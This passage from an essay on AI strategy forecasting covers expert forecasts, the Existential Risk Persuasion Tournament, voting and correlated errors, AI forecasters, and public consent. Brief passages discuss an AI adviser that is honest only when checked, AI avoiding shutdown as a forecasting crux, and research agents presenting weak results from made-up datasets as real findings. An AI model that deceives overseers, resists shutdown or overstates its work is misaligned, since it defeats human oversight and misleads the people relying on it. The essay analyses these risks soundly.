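The second reply is that the evidence against long-range forecasting is weaker than it seems. Kahneman and Klein relied on a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they took to show that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The experts struggled to beat people from other fields, but most of the forecasts covered five years or less, so they couldn't show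 whether longer ones are futile.

The same project also collected a few forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, which the researchers could score in 2022. These forecasts covered two things that change slowly: which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the topics where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

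The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude and the forecasters had little time to think. The researchers also chose topics that they thought forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting. Still, the results suggest that expertise can help people forecast, decades ahead, who will acquire a technology that already exists. An expert on chips and Chinese industry may have a similar advantage in forecasting which countries will build frontier AI, but that advantage wouldn't necessarily extend to predicting what a superintelligent system would do.

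### Companies and governments keep some of the facts private

Nobody outside an AI company knows exactly how much of its research is now done by AI systems, or how its unreleased models behave. Intelligence agencies may know things about foreign projects that the companies don't. An employee can learn her own company's secrets but not its rivals', so probably no single person has all the facts that bear on a decision to slow down AI development.

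Even fairly basic facts can be hard to get. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a median estimate of $35 million for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. According to the Astral Codex Ten post on their forecasts, by 2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Outsiders needed that leak to learn that the estimate was already too low. Open Philanthropy found that this problem is common with long-range forecasts, because the information needed to judge them may be secret, untrustworthy or no longer collected.

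Secrecy is easier to reduce than the other obstacles. Governments can require companies to publish figures, and outside evaluators can work inside them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. Analysts can also infer a lot from chip purchases and hiring. And many secrets wouldn't change anyone's policy if they were revealed.

An insider with full access would still have to convince people. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome. Most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them, and they may not be free to show their evidence. Independent researchers look more trustworthy but know less about the models.

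### The answer depends on what others will do

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to slow down or race. The made-up figures show how good each result is for one company, and the other company's figures are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so a company should slow only if p is above two thirds. Its rival is doing the same calculation, so if each expects the other to slow, both will slow and be glad they did. Both will race if each expects a race, and neither would gain by stopping alone. Even someone who knew everything about alignment and computer chips couldn't predict which will happen, because that depends on what each company expects of the other.

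Her forecast could also change the outcome. If both companies trust her and she announces that both will slow down, each has a reason to slow down. If she predicts a race, she may cause one and then appear to have predicted it correctly. A warning can also look mistaken because governments acted on it and prevented the disaster. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar point about people who think nuclear deterrence is fragile. Even if these people are right about the danger, their forecasts may be wrong, because countries could react to that danger by building more weapons or by supporting disarmament.

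Other people's choices are partly predictable, though. Diplomats often predict what rivals will do by studying their interests and past behaviour. This argument can even favour relying on one person, because someone whom both companies trust could settle the matter by saying what she expects. This would work because people listen to her, even if she had no special insight. Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier had some of this effect. OpenAI matched one of Anthropic's promises, but Mark Zuckerberg still saw no need for a joint slowdown.

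### Part of the question is about values

Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether to accept a 1% higher risk of permanent tyranny in return for a 1% lower risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours notes that society hasn't even agreed on how to evaluate different outcomes.

Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts covers only claims for which there is evidence. In earlier work he treated moral reasoning as a dialogue among people who presume they are equals. On that view, a minister should defer to an engineer about whether inspectors can detect a hidden data centre, but has no similar reason to defer to a philosopher about how bad tyranny is.

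Some people reason better than others about ethics because they know more of the relevant facts, have considered more cases and notice when their principles conflict. One person can therefore find the answer to a moral question, as some early opponents of slavery did when most people around them were wrong. But their neighbours had no agreed test that would have shown who was right, and being right about ethics doesn't entitle a person to rule.

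A more practical reply is that somebody will decide anyway. If nobody holds a vote on whether to train a dangerous model, the head of a company makes the choice. An expert can still help without claiming authority over anyone's values. She could show a government that its policy makes sense only if future generations are ignored, and let the government decide whether to ignore them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

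From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether well-informed people could persuade each other about the largest risks. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. Participants could earn money for accurately forecasting nearer-term events, making arguments that persuaded others, and correctly predicting what other participants would say.

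The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. "Catastrophe" here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the last from the Astral Codex Ten post.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
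| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would have needed evidence about eight times as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. That is strong evidence, but five independent arguments worth a factor of about 1.5 each would nearly have been enough.

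The disagreement wasn't mainly about whether advanced AI will arrive. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose only to 1%. The groups also gave similar forecasts for AI's benchmark scores in 2030.

Karger and colleagues think participants looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely when they couldn't soon be proven wrong. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

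Participants gave more ordinary explanations. They argued in written comment threads, and one said replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, as the institute later did in its adversarial collaboration. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. If he was right, the tournament is weaker evidence about what the best-informed people could do.

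The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap may partly reflect who signed up. The format of the question may also matter. When a separate survey asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of the institute's researchers, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants but didn't say how much.

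The tournament is good evidence that an expert will struggle to convince other capable people. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can find the answer, because one of the 169 participants may have had it and been unable to show it. If humanity survives until 2100, historians still won't know who was right, because survival was only about 1.05 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts'.

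### How the forecasts had done by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
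| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four tests are closely related, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts' forecasts by only about 2.5 to one, compared with about 65 to one if the tests were unrelated.

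The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both areas, but faster change came in only one. Tetlock and colleagues had suggested that specialists have a career incentive to predict events that make their subject look important. That incentive could explain the pattern even if neither group understands technology better than the other, though two areas are too few to be sure.

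Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The questions were easy for these methods because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

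The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-term risk. It had hoped that accuracy would show whose estimates to trust, but the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about human extinction than the least accurate. On this evidence, a government can't find the right estimate of AI risk by looking for the person with the best short-range record.

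Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a weak connection, and only a handful of them were about AI. More will resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, it will be more evidence that the experts are better at predicting how fast AI advances, but not necessarily how dangerous it is.

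### What individuals have done well

The case for individuals is stronger if we look at who first raised the questions. 80,000 Hours credits Carl Shulman and Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and William MacAskill and Toby Ord with first stressing future generations when comparing global problems. It traces the study of wild animal welfare to researchers such as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Most of them worked alone or in pairs on subjects few others took seriously.

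Some individuals have also made good forecasts. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published a year-by-year story, *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, he anticipated broad American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Some of his predictions were too cautious. His story had AI matching human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero came close in late 2022.

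It's hard to know how much of this was luck, because people remember the forecasts that came true. If 200 people had published such stories in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing this well by accident, about four would now seem to have unusual foresight. But few people wrote anything so detailed at the time, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

A fairer test is what someone predicts after becoming known for an earlier success. Kokotajlo and a small team published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. When the team graded its forecasts for 2025, it judged that measurable progress had been about two thirds as fast as predicted. That is a respectable result for such a bold scenario, although the team graded itself. Kokotajlo also expected fast progress in both scenarios, so they don't show how well he would forecast in a period when AI slowed down.

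These successes are of different kinds. Shulman and Bostrom noticed a question about AI systems' moral status that nobody has answered. Kokotajlo answered some questions, but mostly about the next few years of a trend that people could already measure. The parts of *AI 2027* that matter most for strategy, about what happens once AI systems take over AI research, haven't been tested yet.

One person may be much better suited to noticing a question than to answering it. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle in which people have to find one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few get it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. A good question can also be easier to recognize than to think of. It may take an unusual mind to ask whether software could suffer, but other people can see that it's worth asking without knowing any philosophy of mind. People can't usually recognize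 a correct answer as easily, so whoever has one still needs evidence that others can check.

The Astral Codex Ten blogger, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results, still far above both groups' medians. He thought the sceptics' arguments that McCluskey described were poor, which is a fair reason not to defer to the sceptics. But spotting weak arguments doesn't show that his own estimate is right, and he has no better way to test it than they do.

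Funders could treat finding questions and answering them as separate skills. They can afford to pay a lone thinker to look for questions that others have missed, because a failure costs them one salary. If she also claims to have an answer, they could ask her to write down what she expects to happen if she is right, with dates, and what would prove her wrong. They should want other people to check her answer before a government acts on it.

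## What groups and AI systems can add

Other people can check an expert's answer, and they can also make their own estimates and combine them with hers. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical participant's. But asking more people helps much less when they all make the same mistakes.

### Votes and shared mistakes

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first theorem about the accuracy of voting. According to *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem covers majority votes between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. A competent voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Voters are independent if one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

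Suppose 11 people vote independently on whether alignment is hard, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 11 will be right only about 25% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

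Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that real voters are notoriously not independent, and blame the assumption of independence for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. In their own theorem, large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Suppose the available evidence points the right way on 80% of questions and misleads people on the rest. Each voter is right 70% of the time on the first kind of question and 20% on the second, which still averages 60%. Eleven voters now produce a correct majority 74% of the time, almost as often as before. But no crowd can get above 80%, because when the evidence is misleading, extra voters only make a wrong majority more likely. To do better, the voters need better evidence, which is one reason discussion and education matter.

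Averaging forecasts runs into a similar limit. Let r be the correlation between two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If the forecasters are equally accurate, the average of n forecasts is as good as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 100 forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. A million of them would be worth hardly any more, because the figure can never exceed 1 ÷ r. Averaging removes the mistakes that are peculiar to each person and leaves the ones they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low", and that even an unlimited number of sources can be worth much less than a perfect answer.

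It would be hard to measure r for people who work on AI strategy, because measuring their errors requires knowing the right answers. But many of them read the same essays and share the same funders. If r is 0.3, a government that has consulted 100 of them would gain the equivalent of less than 0.01 independent forecasters by consulting ten more. Ten people from another background, such as historians of arms control, might not know much about AI. But if their errors correlated at 0.3 with each other and not at all with the first group's, they would add the equivalent of about 2.7.

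Adding AI systems to the group doesn't avoid the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. The study found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they did, and that more accurate models also shared more errors. The link with accuracy is more worrying, because it suggests that consulting several models could become less useful as each improves.

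In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the study found no way to tell which model was right without an answer key.

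Voting can work even when most individual answers are wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that in a long calculation the wrong answers may be scattered over many values while the right ones agree, so the most common answer is still correct. Voting may work less well on strategy questions, which usually offer a few familiar options, because a wrong option may be popular.

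### When a majority contradicts itself

A group can hold inconsistent views even if every member is consistent. For example, three advisers might agree that a government should slow AI development if, and only if, researchers would use the extra time well and rivals would slow down too.

| | Researchers would use the time well | Rivals would slow down too | The government should slow AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
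| Adviser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser B | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for slowing down but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a better voting rule can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, counts everyone equally, and settles every statement in the same way, based only on what people think of that statement. No such rule can guarantee that the group's views will be complete and consistent.

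Groups usually give up the last condition. They can either vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows, or vote only on the conclusion. These advisers recommend slowing down under the first procedure but not under the second, so a chair who knows their opinions can get the result she wants by choosing the procedure.

Neither procedure is always more accurate. If each adviser independently has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right answer 61% of the time and voting on the conclusion slightly less than half the time. If only one premise is true, the figures are 83% and 89%. So a government that mainly fears missing a good chance to slow down should have its advisers vote on the premises. It should choose the procedure before anyone knows how the advisers will vote.

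Probabilities make outright contradictions easier to avoid, but people can still combine them badly. Say one adviser thinks there is a 90% chance that researchers would use the time well and a 10% chance that rivals would follow, and another thinks the opposite. If each adviser treats the two events as unrelated, each puts the chance of both happening at 9%. But an official who averages their estimates gets 50% for each event, and multiplying those averages gives 25%, a figure that neither adviser believes. She should instead ask each adviser how likely the two events are to happen together.

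### Two groups that argued for eight weeks

Before combining people's opinions, a government could try to improve them through discussion. The persuasion tournament had spread its participants over 59 questions. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a much more focused discussion for their study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024. They recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. People at Open Philanthropy and in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts.

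The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A permanent tyranny over a large and rich population wouldn't count.

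The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since participants worked for many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left out the worried group's own first point, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

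The groups' different expectations about what would happen by 2030 explained little of the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by then that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments would take such a demonstration seriously, and worried participants would become somewhat less concerned if years passed without one. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

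The groups' long-run forecasts differed mainly in timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Their risk estimates for 2100 were much further apart.

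The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. Another agreed, but replied that a complicated argument that fails to persuade good forecasters probably isn't strong enough. Both points seem right, which may be why eight weeks weren't enough to resolve the disagreement.

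The researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so we can infer little from the study about how a discussion of the same evidence would go among people without settled views. The study also found that each group would learn a lot about AI risk from seeing its own peers change their minds. Learning from peers this way is sensible if they have found something new. But if people mostly follow each other, their errors become more correlated and the group's judgment becomes less valuable.

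A government that can't get the two sides to agree could average their estimates, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, gives about 1.7%. Sometimes the choice won't affect policy. One sceptic in the study wrote that the right policy would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because either risk would be far too high.

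### AI forecasters

AI systems can forecast far more cheaply than people can. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

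In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because random variation could hide a small difference. The institute also had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on the newer questions, because it last collected their predictions in 2024.

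Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. Its superforecasters normally work in teams and keep revising their estimates, but those in the benchmark had worked largely alone and revised very little. The company also suspected that some systems were copying prediction-market prices. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 entrants in the benchmark and found that none clearly beat the market prices they had been given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't clearly beat the market either.

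If an AI system mostly copies the market, a government that already knows the market price learns nothing from the system's forecast. The government may even become overconfident because two sources seem to agree. The system would still be useful on the many questions that have no market, if it can forecast as well without a price to copy.

The best AI systems now seem roughly as good as very good human forecasters at predicting events a few months away. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, is more cautious. It compares AI's recent wins to exhibition results but says that nobody can easily dismiss AI forecasters any more.

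Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes other kinds of forecast that AI strategy needs. A government deciding whether to pause AI development wants to know how a pause would change the risk of catastrophe. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on "what if" questions than on ordinary ones, though experts expected gradual improvement.

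Even a good answer to a "what if" question may not show what a pause would cause. Governments might pause because of a frightening discovery, so catastrophes could be more common after pauses even if every pause reduced the risk. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can do that with real governments, but researchers can at least use the game to test whether AI systems confuse what follows a decision with what it causes.

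Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, which Astral Codex Ten lists among the failures. As with the tournament's AI questions, these underestimates may amount to one large mistake. Telling a system to assume fast progress apparently doesn't help, because it raises all its estimates without working out what would follow. No AI forecaster has existed long enough to have a record on questions that take decades to answer.

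### AI systems as strategy researchers

Besides forecasting, a strategist has to decide what to study and notice when her approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on these skills in machine learning research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more for experiments. Those researchers then graded the results.

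The authors gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

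Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Companies have also released stronger models since. Some of the failures, such as ignoring a budget, look fairly easy to fix. The agents' poor sense of what counts as a good answer is a more serious problem for strategy, where standards are vaguer and fewer experiments can show that an idea is wrong.

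Forethought wants developers to build tools that help people think, so that people rely less on AI systems to think for them. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 such tools, several of which would help with problems that one expert can't solve alone. Automated briefings could bring together knowledge from many fields. Confidential monitoring could let a company prove to a rival, without revealing its secrets, that it had slowed down. In the previous section's example, each of two companies should slow down only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Monitoring could give both companies that much confidence without anyone having to trust an expert's prediction.

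Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools for strategic awareness. One turns a vague question about the future into several precise ones and estimates the answer to each. Another uses publicly available information to investigate what might lie behind a public statement. In the third, for scenario planning, a user describes a policy and AI systems play the governments and companies involved, while another AI system, the "game master", decides what happens next. After hundreds of runs, the tool reports the most common outcomes and the moments when a small change made a large difference.

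Forethought admits that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that any bias in the game master would affect every result. Hundreds of runs could therefore give a false sense of precision. If their errors correlate at 0.9, about the level the study of small models found for repeated estimates from one model, 300 runs give only as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The tool could still help a planning team find possibilities it had missed, since the team can judge those for itself.

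Better foresight could also help the wrong people. If it keeps improving with more computing power, the richest governments and companies will be able to see furthest ahead and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought thinks the tools would probably do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but considers that judgment worth revisiting.

### Advice that nobody can check

People usually decide whether to trust an adviser by how her past advice turned out. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* suggests that AI systems could earn trust the same way, by performing consistently in ways people can verify. This should work for questions like those in the Metaculus Cup. But a good short-range record may not carry over to questions about the far future, and in the persuasion tournament such records did not show whose estimates to believe.

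A good record, like a safety test, can't distinguish an honest system from one that is honest only when someone can check. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that her AI adviser is of the second kind. If both kinds would answer every checkable question correctly, a thousand correct answers leave the chance at 10%. She would need different evidence, perhaps from researchers who can examine what happens inside the model. The problem is most serious when she asks whether to slow AI development, since the company that trained the adviser may have a lot to lose if the answer is yes.

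A second AI system could review the first one's advice, but the two may make the same mistakes. Having one system attack the advice and another defend it would probably help more, because the minister would hear objections she wouldn't have thought of. She would still have to judge which side won, and a skilled debater can make a bad argument sound good. She can reduce that risk by asking for short arguments whose sources and calculations her staff can check.

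So the minister should often ask an AI system for reasons instead of a verdict. To act on a verdict such as "don't pause", she has to trust the system. But if it says that a planned treaty doesn't cover a cheap way of hiding computer chips, her engineers can investigate and use what they find even if the system is unreliable, just as a government can act on a tip from an informer it doesn't trust. This works well for missing facts and flaws in a plan, but much less well for a sweeping judgment about the next thousand years, which contains few parts that anyone can test separately.

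Whether people can safely leave a question to AI systems depends partly on how well the systems would answer it. People might hand over decisions too readily because the systems are impressive, or refuse good help because the idea frightens them. It seems sensible to start with questions where a mistake would show quickly and people could correct it. For example, an AI system might decide which studies of export controls to read first, but not whether a government should give up its ability to shut the system down, because people might be unable to reverse that decision if it was a mistake.

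The other issue is whether an AI system should be the one to decide, even if it would decide well.

### Questions for the public

Some defenders of democracy argue that large groups tend to find the right answer, often relying on Condorcet's theorem, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note. This is a weak basis for public decisions about AI. If most voters have read the same misleading story, a small expert group may well be more accurate. A better argument for democracy is that some decisions belong to the people who will live with them, just as a patient can refuse an operation even if her doctor is right that she needs it.

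The comparison is imperfect because a patient decides about her own body, while one country's decision to race or slow down affects everyone else. That difference gives more people a claim to be heard, without giving the expert any more right to decide alone.

The table divides each of four decisions into a factual part, which doesn't need a vote, and a part that seems to need public consent.

| Decision | What experts or AI systems could work out | What the public should decide |
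| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing AI | How much a delay would change the risk of catastrophe | How much risk, lost benefit and government power to accept |
| Control of AI | Which arrangements would prevent misuse or a seizure of power | Who holds the power and how people can remove them |
| Legal protection for AI systems | What a system is like inside and how it responds to different treatment | What protection to give when doubts remain |
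| Handing decisions to AI | Where the systems are reliable | Which powers people must keep, however good the systems are |

Public consent matters most when a decision would be hard to undo. A new government can repeal a bad tax, but if a government gives an AI system permanent control of the police, later voters may no longer be able to choose anything. An ordinary majority at a single election seems too little for decisions like that, and many countries already require more to change their constitutions.

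Some AI companies accept that they shouldn't settle such matters themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants the model to behave, leaves open long-run questions about relations between humans and AI. Anthropic hopes that wider and wiser institutions will answer them. This aim is welcome, but the company also makes choices that affect the answers, such as what its models say about their own feelings and who gets access to the strongest ones. People may build habits and laws around those choices before any public process begins.

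The division between facts and values is also harder to maintain when experts disagree. A legislature might decide to accept at most a 5% risk of existential catastrophe and leave the estimate to specialists. Development could continue under the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% but would have to stop under the worried group's 20%. The ordinary average of the two is above the limit, while their geometric mean is below it. Officials who chose whose estimates to use and how to combine them would in effect be making the decision the legislature thought it had made. The legislature should therefore set those rules itself before the estimates come in.

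Public decisions are also slow, and an intelligence explosion might leave very little time. Legislators could decide in advance what should trigger a pause, who may order it, and when it expires unless they renew it. An official could then act within hours, possibly on an AI system's warning, under rules that the public had a chance to debate and can still change.
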